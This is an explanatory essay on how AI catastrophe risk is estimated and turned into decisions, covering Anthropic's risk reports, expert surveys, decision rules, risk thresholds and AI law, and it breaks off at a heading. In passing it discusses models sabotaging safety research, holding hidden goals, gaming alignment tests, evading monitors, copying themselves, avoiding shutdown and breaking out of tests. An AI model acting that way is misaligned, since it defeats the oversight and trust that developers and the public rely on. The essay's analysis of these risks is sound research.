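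Verbal ratings are imprecise, however. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of up to 10%, whereas American intelligence agencies use it for 5% to 20%. Anthropic presumably means something far smaller by "very low", since neither range would be tolerable for a global catastrophe, but readers have to guess how much smaller. If the term covers everything from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, the risk could rise a hundredfold without a change in the rating. Anthropic had to add a comparison to its April rating, "very low, but higher than for previous models", because the scale was too coarse to show the increase.

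Undefined terms also make mistakes harder to notice. In the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) originally described the alignment risk as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body, then corrected the summary to "very low" in late June. Seven weeks later, the company raised its rating to "low". Because neither term was defined, an outsider could not have told from the evidence which of the two original ratings was the mistake.

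Probabilities would also make clear which event a rating is about. Anthropic gives priority to sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. Suppose, with invented figures, that this likelihood is otherwise 2%, and that a model has a 1% chance of committing such sabotage. The sabotage would add one percentage point, so the model adds

1% × 1 percentage point = 0.01 percentage points,

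or one in ten thousand. Someone might sensibly call that very low. If the catastrophe would kill a billion people, it is also an expected loss of 100,000 lives.

Anthropic could publish numerical estimates even if its staff do not agree on one number. It could ask each expert for a range and publish all of them, as researchers have done for cyberattacks and epidemics. If most answers fell below one in 10,000 but a few were near 1%, readers would see a disagreement that the phrase "very low" conceals. The answers would still be opinions, and company employees might lean towards reassuring ones.

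### Can a safety case carry a probability?

Bowman and colleagues called their document a risk report rather than a safety case because they wanted to describe the existing level of risk without claiming that it met a preset target. This is more candid than declaring success against a vague standard, but it also means nobody can say in advance which findings would make the risk too high.

Some parts of such a case can have well-founded probabilities. Suppose testers stage 100 harmful acts by a model and the monitoring system catches 95. Its detection rate for acts like those is then between about 89% and 98%, at 95% confidence. Real sabotage could be better hidden, so that rate is probably too optimistic, but engineers can measure it, repeat the test and improve the system. There is no collection of similar models known to have hidden goals from which to calculate the chance that a new model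 has one, so any number for that chance would mostly express a degree of belief.

A total that combines both kinds of number is only as reliable as its least reliable important input. Reactor engineers who used fault trees had the same difficulty with human error, but they had records for pumps and valves. A more modest use of probabilities is to find out which claims most affect the decision. If raising the estimated chance of a hidden goal from 0.1% to 5% makes an acceptable risk unacceptable, but doubling the estimated rate of monitoring failures does not, research on hidden goals should come first.

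Claims about risk can also be testable without an overall estimate. METR complained that Anthropic never stated how much misaligned behaviour, or what kind, would count as evidence of a dangerous goal. The company could commit to a figure before testing. It could also name long tasks that it expects a model to fail, and reconsider the argument if the model succeeds. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, criticises AI companies more broadly for not structuring their claims about risk so that others can cleanly verify or refute them. She adds that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or only taught them to do well on alignment tests. An auditor who confirms that a company ran its tests may still be unable to tell which has happened.

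The reports are nevertheless specific enough to criticize, and METR had much more to examine than if Anthropic had published only a probability. Mowshowitz was sceptical of the reports at first but came to value them because Anthropic had disclosed alarming information when it didn't have to.

### Whose risk the ratings describe

In its February Risk Report, Anthropic promised to consider both marginal and absolute risk. It defines absolute risk as the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had similar models and practices. Considering absolute risk is useful because it prevents a company from excusing itself on the grounds that it is only one of many. If five developers each had an independent 0.2% chance a year of causing a catastrophe through a misaligned model, the marginal risk from each would be about 0.2 percentage points a year, and the absolute risk would be about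 1%. But the report's summary gives only one overall rating for each risk category, so readers of the summary cannot tell whether "very low" describes the marginal or the absolute risk.

Pointing to competitors' equally flawed models is a weak excuse for this risk, as it is for other harms that add up across developers. If an Anthropic model corrupts safety research inside the company, a rival's model would not have corrupted the same research.

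Anthropic concluded in February that its continued development and deployment passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because the risks were low and staying in business let it do beneficial work. The benefits it listed included making safety practices practical for others and informing the world about AI. Checking that conclusion would require comparing the risk with the break-even probability, at which the expected harm equals the benefits. "Very low" could describe a yearly risk of one in ten thousand or one in ten million, but if the harm were the loss of a billion lives, offsetting the first risk would take benefits worth 100,000 lives a year and offsetting the second would take benefits worth only 100.

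## Expert forecasts of AI catastrophe

Anthropic's risk reports concern particular models, which staff can test and outsiders can examine. Many of the best-known forecasts in AI safety instead give the probability that AI of any kind, from any developer, will cause a catastrophe within years or decades. These forecasts rest almost entirely on judgement, because there are no past cases to calculate from and experts do not agree on how such a catastrophe would happen.

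### A survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

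The survey divided AI risk into 24 areas, ranging from discrimination to AI that pursues its own goals, and experts rated the severity of harm only in areas they knew. For each of those areas, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would add no new protections against AI risks ("business as usual"), and once assuming that companies and governments would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

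Under business as usual, the experts' average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% in 18 of the 24 areas. With pragmatic efforts, it was above 10% in five areas and at least 5% in all 24. The table lists four of the highest-rated areas. "Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception or self-copying that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or the system's own aims.

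| Risk area | Business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralization of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Races between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

These figures are alarming, but "catastrophic" covered very different outcomes, including more than a million deaths, a financial loss of over $100 billion, and a global loss of privacy. A loss of $100 billion is only about 0.1% of annual world output. The researchers had raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some of the harms already cost more than that each year. An expert who added up five years of such losses would start at over $50 billion, more than half the new threshold. One participant also asked whether the survey meant absolute or marginal harm.

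The averages can also hide disagreement. If 80 experts out of 100 say 2% and the other 20 say 60%, the average is 13.6%, although most of them think a catastrophe is very unlikely. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes. The panel may also lean towards concern, because some members nominated themselves and all of them judged dangers in their own specialities. The researchers say that the figures summarize beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. They found the figures consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which is a loose check, since 1% is within an order of magnitude of 10%.

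The estimates for the 18 areas also cannot simply be combined into an overall probability, because the survey had no question about how the risks are related. With exactly a 10% chance of catastrophe in each area, the chance of at least one would be 85% if all were independent, but 10% if one underlying failure caused either all 18 catastrophes or none.

Comparisons between areas may not be much more reliable than the percentages, because the five areas with the highest average severity were nearly tied, scoring between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th by severity but eighth when all the experts chose the three areas that worried them most. The estimated benefit of pragmatic efforts is also hard to interpret. The survey left the efforts largely undefined, and average severity fell by a similar amount in every area, perhaps because many experts lowered all their ratings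 by about the same amount.

### Skeptics and concerned experts

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed about the long-term danger of AI to spend eight weeks finding out why. There were 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, all specialists. The concerned group had been recommended by people in the effective altruism movement and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilization never recovers. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives initial medians of 0.1% for the skeptics and 25% for the concerned group. The institute had picked people who disagreed strongly, so this 250-fold gap does not show how far experts in general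 differ.

The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Afterward, the skeptics' forecast was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%, still about 170 times apart. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarize the other's case well. Academics commonly hold on to their views too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with an opponent reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% called it complicated.

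The discussion did clarify the disagreement. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in almost all economically important mental work (medians of 90% and 88%). They differed on how soon AI would far surpass humans at everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic in 2450. The groups were much closer, at 40% and 30%, when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, such as very low well-being.

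Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers should bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, but the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. The skeptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps but said that real demonstrations would change their views. The agent break-ins of 2026 are closer to such a demonstration than anything available in 2023, although breaking out of a test does not show that a system could survive an attempt to shut it down.

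The distrust of long arguments is reasonable if a catastrophe requires many things to go wrong. If it takes five independent steps, each with a 50% chance, its probability is about 3%. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary points out that the concerned group thought survival requires many things to go right. If five independent safeguards must all hold, and each has a 90% chance of holding, the probability of catastrophe is 41%. Neither calculation shows which description is correct.

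### Whether policy should use the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on such estimates. They say there is no suitable reference class for a base rate, no validated theory for calculating the probability, and no forecaster with a calibrated record on events this rare.

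The two groups' arguments illustrate the problem with reference classes. The concerned participants compared AI to the arrival of humans, who drove many large mammals to extinction. The skeptics compared it to other changes in the world, which are usually slow. These comparisons lead to very different forecasts. Forecasters have no record that shows which comparison is right, and no equivalent of the physics that astronomers use to calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth.

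A good record on ordinary questions is only limited evidence of skill at forecasting rare disasters. Nobody could score a forecast of human extinction that came true, and forecasts of other rare disasters are also hard to test. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, and none of them happens. That result had a 37% chance if the forecaster was right and a 90% chance if the true probability of each disaster was 0.1%, so it favours the lower figure by a factor of only about 2.5.

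One reply is that decisions imply probabilities anyway. If delaying a kind of AI would cost $100 billion and could prevent a catastrophe valued at $100 trillion, a government that weighs costs and benefits and refuses to delay is acting as if the chance of catastrophe were below 0.1%, the break-even probability. Governments therefore cannot avoid the question of how likely a catastrophe is, but it doesn't follow that experts can answer it.

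A more persuasive reply is that even a very wide range can inform some decisions. With eight billion people alive, a 0.12% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 9.6 million lives, and a 20% chance means 1.6 billion. A measure that removed one-hundredth of the risk would save an expected 96,000 lives by the skeptics' estimate and 16 million by the other group's. If it cost a few billion dollars, both groups should support it. Many skeptics considered their own forecasts worryingly high. The two groups could still reasonably disagree about halting AI development, which would cost far more. However, this argument holds only if the true probability lies within the range, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objections apply to low estimates as much as to high ones.

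Defenders of forecasting also say that people who refuse to estimate a probability still make a judgement but hide it, as Anthropic does with its undefined ratings. But a figure such as 21.5% can mislead because it looks like a measurement. Saeri and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many frameworks for managing risk. The frameworks they cite are for dams, whose engineers have records of past failures. Narayanan and Kapoor's critique is a good reason not to apply such a limit to a survey average, but a weaker reason not to ask experts at all, since their answers can still show which measures are worthwhile across a wide range of views.

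### Belief and plausibility

A single probability does not show how much evidence it is based on. Lohn (2026) therefore recommends two further measures in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it.

Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. Your belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because you know of one star. The plausibility is 4/6, because all three unseen faces could also have stars. You might put the probability at 1/3, the share of stars among the faces you have seen. If the next face you see is blank, belief stays at 1/6 but plausibility falls to 3/6. Once you have seen every face, belief, plausibility and probability are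 equal.

An expert's view of catastrophe can be written as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that it will happen, N is certainty that it will not, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1. Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and Lohn calculates the probability as

p = C / (C + N).

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
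| Well-informed expert: [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ignorant expert: [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

Both experts would answer "25%" in a survey. The well-informed expert has no gaps in the evidence and thinks catastrophe has one chance in four. The ignorant expert has hardly any evidence either way, so a small discovery could change their answer a lot. Raising C by 0.001 would move it from 25% to 40%, but would barely change the well-informed expert's answer. The ignorant expert's probability also depends on the formula, and would be 49.9% if we instead divided ignorance equally between the two outcomes.

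Lohn shows that the skeptics and the concerned group could have the same belief in catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much is unknown. For example, the triplets [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] both assign 0.0005 to belief in catastrophe, but they give probabilities of 0.1% and 25%. He accepts that the groups' arguments suggest they also differ about the evidence for catastrophe, but nobody asked them the extra question that would have settled this.

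Combining several people's evidence is harder. In Lohn's courtroom example, Mrs Peacock is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard, while Miss Scarlett is 75% reliable and accuses Professor Plum. Only one man can be guilty, so the witnesses can't both be reliable. An unreliable witness provides no information in either direction. The possible combinations have these weights:

- Both reliable: 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, which is impossible
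- Only Mrs Peacock reliable: 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2
- Only Miss Scarlett reliable: 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15
- Neither reliable: 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05

Dempster's rule, the best-known method for combining such evidence, discards the impossible case and divides the other weights by their total of 0.4. This gives 0.5 for Mustard's guilt, 0.375 for Plum's, and 0.125 for ignorance. The plausibility of Mustard's guilt is 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625.

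The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh objected that Dempster's rule can give absurd results when evidence conflicts strongly. Suppose one doctor is 99% certain that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% certain of concussion, and each gives a brain tumour the remaining 1%. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both allow, with a weight of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule discards everything else and divides 0.0001 by itself, which makes the tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

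Yager's rule avoids this by counting conflict as ignorance. For the doctors, it would assign 99.99% to ignorance. For the jury, it would assign a belief of only 0.2 to Mustard's guilt and 0.65 to ignorance. This is more cautious, but it can also discard useful evidence.

Forecasts of AI catastrophe can depend heavily on the method used to combine expert opinions. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each opinion is ignorance, their combined belief is 32%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, Dempster's rule gives 4.2%. Both calculations assume that the experts have independent evidence, but people who study AI risk have mostly read the same arguments. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn describes logarithmic pooling, which works somewhat like an average and would give about 17% if neither opinion included ignorance.

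Lohn acknowledges these problems and says the main aim is to communicate uncertainty better, not to produce more accurate numbers. He advises policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against it. These extra questions would have made the Delphi results much easier to interpret.

However, plausibility can be close to 1 for almost any outcome that nobody understands well, including a great benefit from AI. A plausibility of 0.997 is therefore little more than a claim that the outcome is possible. Lohn suggests that such numbers may motivate more aggressive policy, but they are a better argument for research, since they mostly measure ignorance.

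### Harms that nobody has listed

Experts can give probabilities only for the harms they are asked about. The Delphi study took its 24 areas from earlier lists of AI risks, so its forecasts could easily miss a danger that those lists left out. *Dark Speculation* proposes filling this gap by having scenario writers imagine new ways AI could cause a disaster and insurance underwriters estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do.

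Suppose a first round of writing produces ten scenarios, each with a 0.1% chance a year of causing $200 billion in damage, for a total expected cost of $2 billion a year. If new scenarios from a second round add only $100 million to that yearly cost, the list may be nearly complete. If they add another $2 billion, there are probably many more to find. Comparing the rounds therefore provides some evidence about dangers that nobody has yet described, which a survey with a fixed list cannot provide.

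Scenario writers shouldn't estimate the probabilities themselves, because detailed stories tend to seem more probable than they are. Underwriters are used to pricing unusual risks, but they have no claims records for AI catastrophes, so their estimates are still judgements. The scenarios do give them something more definite to judge than "harm from dangerous capabilities". Underwriters also have a commercial reason to overestimate the risk, because an insurer that charges too little can go bankrupt.

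### From a whole technology to one deployment

All these forecasts concern many models from many developers over years or decades, while a company decides about one model at a time. To use a forecast for that decision, the company would need to know what share of the total risk its model adds. If the Delphi figure of 21% for weapons and cyberattacks is right, deploying a model that accounts for a thousandth of that risk adds 0.021 percentage points over five years, while deploying one that accounts for a tenth adds 2.1 points.

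The forecasts provide no way to choose between these shares. As with open-weight models, the share depends on what is already available, and it could be negative if the model mainly helps defenders. Tests of the particular model, like those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, are much better evidence of its share. A company would be mistaken to cite a 20% chance of extinction as a reason not to release a minor update, or 0.12% as proof that its new model is safe.

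The search for cruxes is more useful to a single developer than the forecasts. Both groups agreed that it would matter if an evaluator found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. A company that gets this result for a new model has a reason to reconsider releasing it, whichever group's forecast for 2100 is right.

The forecasts are better suited to decisions about the whole industry, such as security standards that every developer must meet, because both cover the same range of models. If protections lower the chance of catastrophe from 21% to 12%, and the loss is only the minimum of $100 billion, they are worth $9 billion over five years. If the experts have overestimated the reduction tenfold, the protections are still worth $900 million.

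## Rules for turning an uncertain risk into a decision

Two people can agree that a deployment has a 3% chance of causing serious harm and still disagree about whether to go ahead, because they follow different decision rules. Some rules need a good estimate of the probability, some need only a rough range, and others don't use probability at all.

### One decision under several rules

Suppose a developer has a new model that will turn out to be either harmless or harmful. The developer can deploy it as is, deploy it with safeguards, or hold it back. The table gives invented payoffs, which could stand for millions of dollars. Regret is how much worse a result is than the best one available in the same circumstances.

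| Option | If harmless | If harmful | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | +100 | −10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 |
| Deploy with safeguards | +80 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Expected value is the average payoff, weighted by probability. If p is the probability that the model is harmful, deploying it without safeguards has an expected value of

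100(1 − p) − 10,000p = 100 − 10,100p,

and deploying it with safeguards has an expected value of

80(1 − p) − 1,000p = 80 − 1,080p.

The two are equal when p is about 0.22%, and the second falls to zero at about 7.4%. The developer should therefore deploy without safeguards below 0.22%, add safeguards between 0.22% and 7.4%, and hold back above that. An estimate of "somewhere between 0.5% and 5%" is precise enough, because safeguards are the best choice at both ends of that range.

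Maximin means choosing the option with the best worst-case result, which here is holding back, because it cannot lose anything. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, which here is also holding back. The two rules would disagree if better safeguards limited the loss to 50. Deploying with those safeguards would then have a largest regret of 50, so minimax regret would favour it, but maximin would still favour holding back.

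Neither rule uses p, so both would lead to the same decision if the chance of harm were one in a billion. The economist John Harsanyi made this objection to maximin in 1975. He imagined a New Yorker choosing between a bad job at home and a much better one in Chicago, which the person would have to fly there to take. Because the plane might crash, a person following maximin would take the bad job.

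The best argument for expected value is that it accounts for how likely each outcome is and usually does well on average over many separate decisions. But a single catastrophe can end the series of decisions. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that expected value can classify an extremely severe harm as a minimal risk if it is improbable enough. In the table, a developer who puts p at 0.2% would deploy without safeguards, accepting a one in 500 chance of losing 10,000 to gain an extra 20. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety decisions under high uncertainty and has trouble with harms that can't be expressed in money.

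A possible compromise is robust decision making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks. They test each option against many plausible futures and look for one that does acceptably in most of them. Suppose p could be anything from 0 to 10%. The expected value of deploying with safeguards would never be more than 28 below that of the best option. Holding back could be 100 below, and deploying without safeguards 910 below. Deploying with safeguards is the robust choice, even though neither maximin nor minimax regret would select it. The method is largely untested for advanced AI, and someone must still decide which futures are plausible.

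### When the worst case should decide

Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) defends maximin only under certain conditions, most of which come from John Rawls. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities and care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. The other options must have possible outcomes that they could hardly accept. Gardiner adds that these outcomes must be realistic, not just logically possible.

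These conditions exclude most of the decisions in the earlier cases. Driverless taxis fail the first condition because Waymo's rate for most kinds of crash is well known. The developer in the table also fails it if the estimate of 0.5% to 5% is trustworthy. An AI catastrophe comes closer to meeting the conditions, since its probability is very uncertain and its outcome unacceptable. People mainly dispute whether it meets the second. Someone who expects AI to bring little beyond convenience can accept maximin, but anyone who expects it to cure major diseases will care a great deal about the gains.

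Sunstein's more basic objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), is that they forbid every option, including doing nothing. Banning nuclear power prevents reactor accidents but may lead to more pollution from coal. In the payoff table, holding back looks safe only because its payoffs are zero. Suppose an epidemic might occur that would cause a loss of 20,000 unless scientists had the model to help stop it. Every option could then end in a serious loss, so a rule against risking one would permit none of them. Maximin would still give an answer, but it would now favour deploying with safeguards. Sunstein did accept a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

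The philosopher Daniel Steel answers the charge in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) by requiring precautions to be proportional, which means both consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the principle that recommends it does not also forbid it. The efficient choice is the consistent precaution that gives up the least. Suppose the principle is to avoid any plausible loss above 5,000. It rules out deploying the model without safeguards. If holding the model back could lead to an epidemic, the principle rules out holding back too. Otherwise, holding back and adding safeguards are both consistent, but adding safeguards is more efficient because it gives up only 20 when the model is harmless, compared with 100 for holding back.

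Steel's version is much more useful than a general instruction to be careful, but it depends on the level of harm chosen and on how much evidence makes a harm plausible. If the principle ruled out any plausible loss above 500, it would rule out the safeguards as well. If a vivid story is enough evidence, the principle has the same weakness as Hansson's mere possibility argument.

Official texts usually contain milder versions of the precautionary principle. Developers who sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, recognize the principle's importance where science does not yet allow a complete assessment of a risk. The Code's only conclusion from this is that, when developers identify risks, they should consider how quickly people are adopting AI and how quickly it is improving.

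### Limits on probability in other industries

Regulators of established technologies often set a maximum probability for a given harm. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compares safety rules in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries. The table combines some of its figures with others from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of GovAI.

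| Industry | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Failure that prevents safe flight and landing | One in a billion per flight-hour |
| US nuclear power | Damage to a reactor core | One in 10,000 per reactor per year |
| US nuclear power | Large release of radioactivity | One in a million per reactor per year |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, broadly acceptable below one in a million |

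The limits look very different partly because they use different units of exposure. Aircraft flying 50 million hours a year at the aviation limit would have one such failure every 20 years, while a hundred reactors at the American limit would have one damaged core every 100 years.

When a risk falls between the two British limits, operators must reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. ALARP can therefore require safeguards that an expected-value test would reject. If p in the payoff table is 0.15%, safeguards cost about 20 and prevent an expected loss of 13.5, so they fail the expected-value test. But a cost of 20 is not grossly disproportionate to a benefit of 13.5, so a regulator applying ALARP would probably still require them.

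An organization can set a risk threshold before seeing the risk estimate, which makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. A threshold also lets a regulator treat different dangers consistently, for example by applying the same limit on expected deaths to cyberattacks and biological weapons.

Setting the limit is difficult, however. Koessler and colleagues cite a comparison in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the country and industry. Many regulators copied a limit from elsewhere. Maritime regulators did try to account for benefits. They used airline revenue to measure how much benefit aviation provides for each death it risks, then applied the same ratio to ships. This method would work badly for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such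 as scientific discoveries.

A threshold can also make a decision more sensitive to the estimate. Suppose a regulator allows at most a 1% chance of losing more than 500 and at most a 0.1% chance of losing more than 5,000. If p is 0.5%, the developer in the payoff table is allowed to deploy only with safeguards. If p is 5%, it cannot deploy at all, even though deploying with safeguards still has a positive expected value. So the range of 0.5% to 5%, which was precise enough for the expected-value rule, is too wide to settle the decision under this one.

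### From risk thresholds to capability thresholds

The main objection to risk thresholds for AI is that risk estimates are too unreliable. Koessler and colleagues accept this, and also warn that companies will have a reason to produce low estimates if a high one blocks a release. But they think capability thresholds have a serious weakness too, because a model's capabilities are only a proxy for the harm it might do. They therefore recommend setting a risk threshold first, then modeling how the harm could occur to find the capability level at which the risk would become unacceptable. Companies would base their decisions mainly on that capability threshold, because they can test capabilities more reliably than they can estimate risk.

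A government could use Righetti's bioterrorism model to turn a limit on risk into a capability threshold. Suppose it decides that AI may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the annual risk of a terrorist epidemic. In the model, raising the share of STEM graduates who could make a virus from 1% to 11%, with nothing else changed, adds about 0.32 points. AI would therefore reach the limit if it raised that share by about three percentage points, and the government could set the threshold at that increase.

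The inputs are uncertain. Righetti thought the true rate at which these graduates attempt attacks could be ten times lower or higher than his central figure. The capability threshold would be a rise of about 31 points at the lower rate and 0.3 points at the higher one. The trial with 153 novices was also far too small to detect a rise of three points. This is why Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without determining them. Companies would also consider expert judgement and established principles of safe design, such as having several independent safeguards.

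Researchers found in 2024 that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely it was to do so. Such thresholds can be too strict, because attackers may have no access to the model or society may improve its defences. In April 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reported that companies still relied mainly on capability thresholds, which mostly capture the possibility of harm. Many companies also left out a safety margin for errors in their tests or safeguards. Anthropic's Risk Reports go further by rating overall risk, but only in undefined words such as "low".

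The European Commission's Code requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk that the most advanced models pose. They may give the estimate in words, such as "unlikely", or as a range of percentages. To decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities and add a safety margin. Including risk estimates in the tiers is optional, so a company can follow the Code by estimating a probability and then deciding on the basis of capabilities alone.

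Companies also choose their own limits. CSET, the Georgetown centre that published Lohn's brief on belief and plausibility, stresses that companies must at least set these limits in advance, which prevents them from adjusting their tolerance when a launch is due. This protection is incomplete because the Code lets a company revise its framework if it records how and why. As with Anthropic's narrower definition of its threshold for new weapons, outsiders would have to judge whether a change corrected a mistake or loosened the limits to allow a particular model.

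### The AI Act's definition and its lists

The EU's AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, but it assigns most systems to a risk level by their purpose. Article 5 prohibits certain practices, such as inferring employees' emotions at work. Systems count as high-risk if they are part of certain regulated products or are intended for a use the Act lists as sensitive, such as helping judges interpret the law. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks and reduce them to an acceptable level. Most other systems face few or no requirements.

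Probability matters at some points in the Act. A provider can argue that a system on the list of sensitive uses poses no significant risk and should not count as high-risk. The European Commission can add a use to the list if its risk is at least as great as that of the uses already there. Some prohibitions apply only if a system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Gasiola and colleagues note that neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines provide a method for calculating risk, so a great deal depends on how people interpret the definition of risk.

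The rules begin by defining the event whose probability is in question. A forecast of a 40% chance of rain could mean that it rains at some point on 40% of such days, or that it will rain for 40% of the day. In the second case, some rain is almost certain. Similarly, a provider can make a system look safe by reporting the risk per conversation instead of per year.

The next choice is how to treat ignorance. An assessor can use the upper end of a confidence interval to be cautious, or the lower end to avoid unnecessary regulation. An assessor who only counts past events would assign zero probability to a harm that has never occurred. Gasiola and colleagues warn that this method rewards providers for collecting little data. They call it "risk hacking" when a provider picks the interpretation that gives the lowest risk, and suggest requiring estimates under several interpretations.

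Under the payoff table, the decision can depend on whether one uses the observed rate of harm or the upper 95% limit on its probability. Suppose a developer can realistically simulate an entire deployment, and 30 simulations produce no harm. The observed rate is zero, which favours deploying without safeguards, but the upper limit is about 10%, which favours holding back. After 1,000 harmless simulations, the upper limit falls to 0.3%, which favours deploying with safeguards. It takes about 1,350 harmless simulations to justify deploying without them. If regulators use the upper limit, developers have a reason to test more, but the limit can remain high for a harmless system when realistic tests are scarce.

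Severity is also hard to measure, especially for harm to fundamental rights. An EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred, but there is no obvious price for damage to free expression or democracy. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking such harms instead of pricing them. They also argue that the Act implicitly puts severity first, because lawmakers decided which uses could do the gravest harm, and probability mostly matters afterwards, when it can move a system to a lower risk level.

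This order saves effort, since nobody has to estimate probabilities for harms that would be minor. It also makes the initial classification hard for a company to manipulate. But a use can be put on the list because of a severe outcome that nobody has shown to be likely, which brings back the problem with possibility claims.

*Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, objects on similar grounds that the Act bans certain uses, such as emotion recognition at work and in schools, regardless of what an assessment of their costs and benefits would show. This is only partly right. The Act permits emotion recognition at work for medical or safety reasons, which Gasiola and colleagues take as evidence that lawmakers weighed a system's purpose against its harm. But lawmakers did this once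 for a whole category, so a company with an unusually accurate and useful system outside those exceptions cannot ask for a separate assessment.

Whether that is a fault depends on which errors are more common. A list will sometimes ban a system that does more good than harm, while case-by-case assessment will sometimes approve a harmful one, particularly if the company that wants to sell it also estimates the risk. Lists are therefore most defensible where the benefits are small or the company's estimates are hard to check.

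### California and New York

California and New York have laws for the most advanced models that are based on harm instead of use. California's law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, through a single incident of certain kinds. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing such risks, but the law does not set a maximum acceptable level of risk.

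As passed by New York's legislature in June 2025, the RAISE Act would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model if this created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after she and legislators agreed on changes that brought it closer to California's law.

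Both texts are exact about severity but vague about probability. The phrase "foreseeable and material" determines which risks a developer has to consider, and might include a fairly small chance of a very large disaster. "Unreasonable" suggests weighing the risk against the benefits of deployment and the cost of safeguards, much as expected value does. This standard is more flexible than a fixed number, but a developer may not learn what it means until a court decides, possibly after the harm has happened.

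### Who has to prove what

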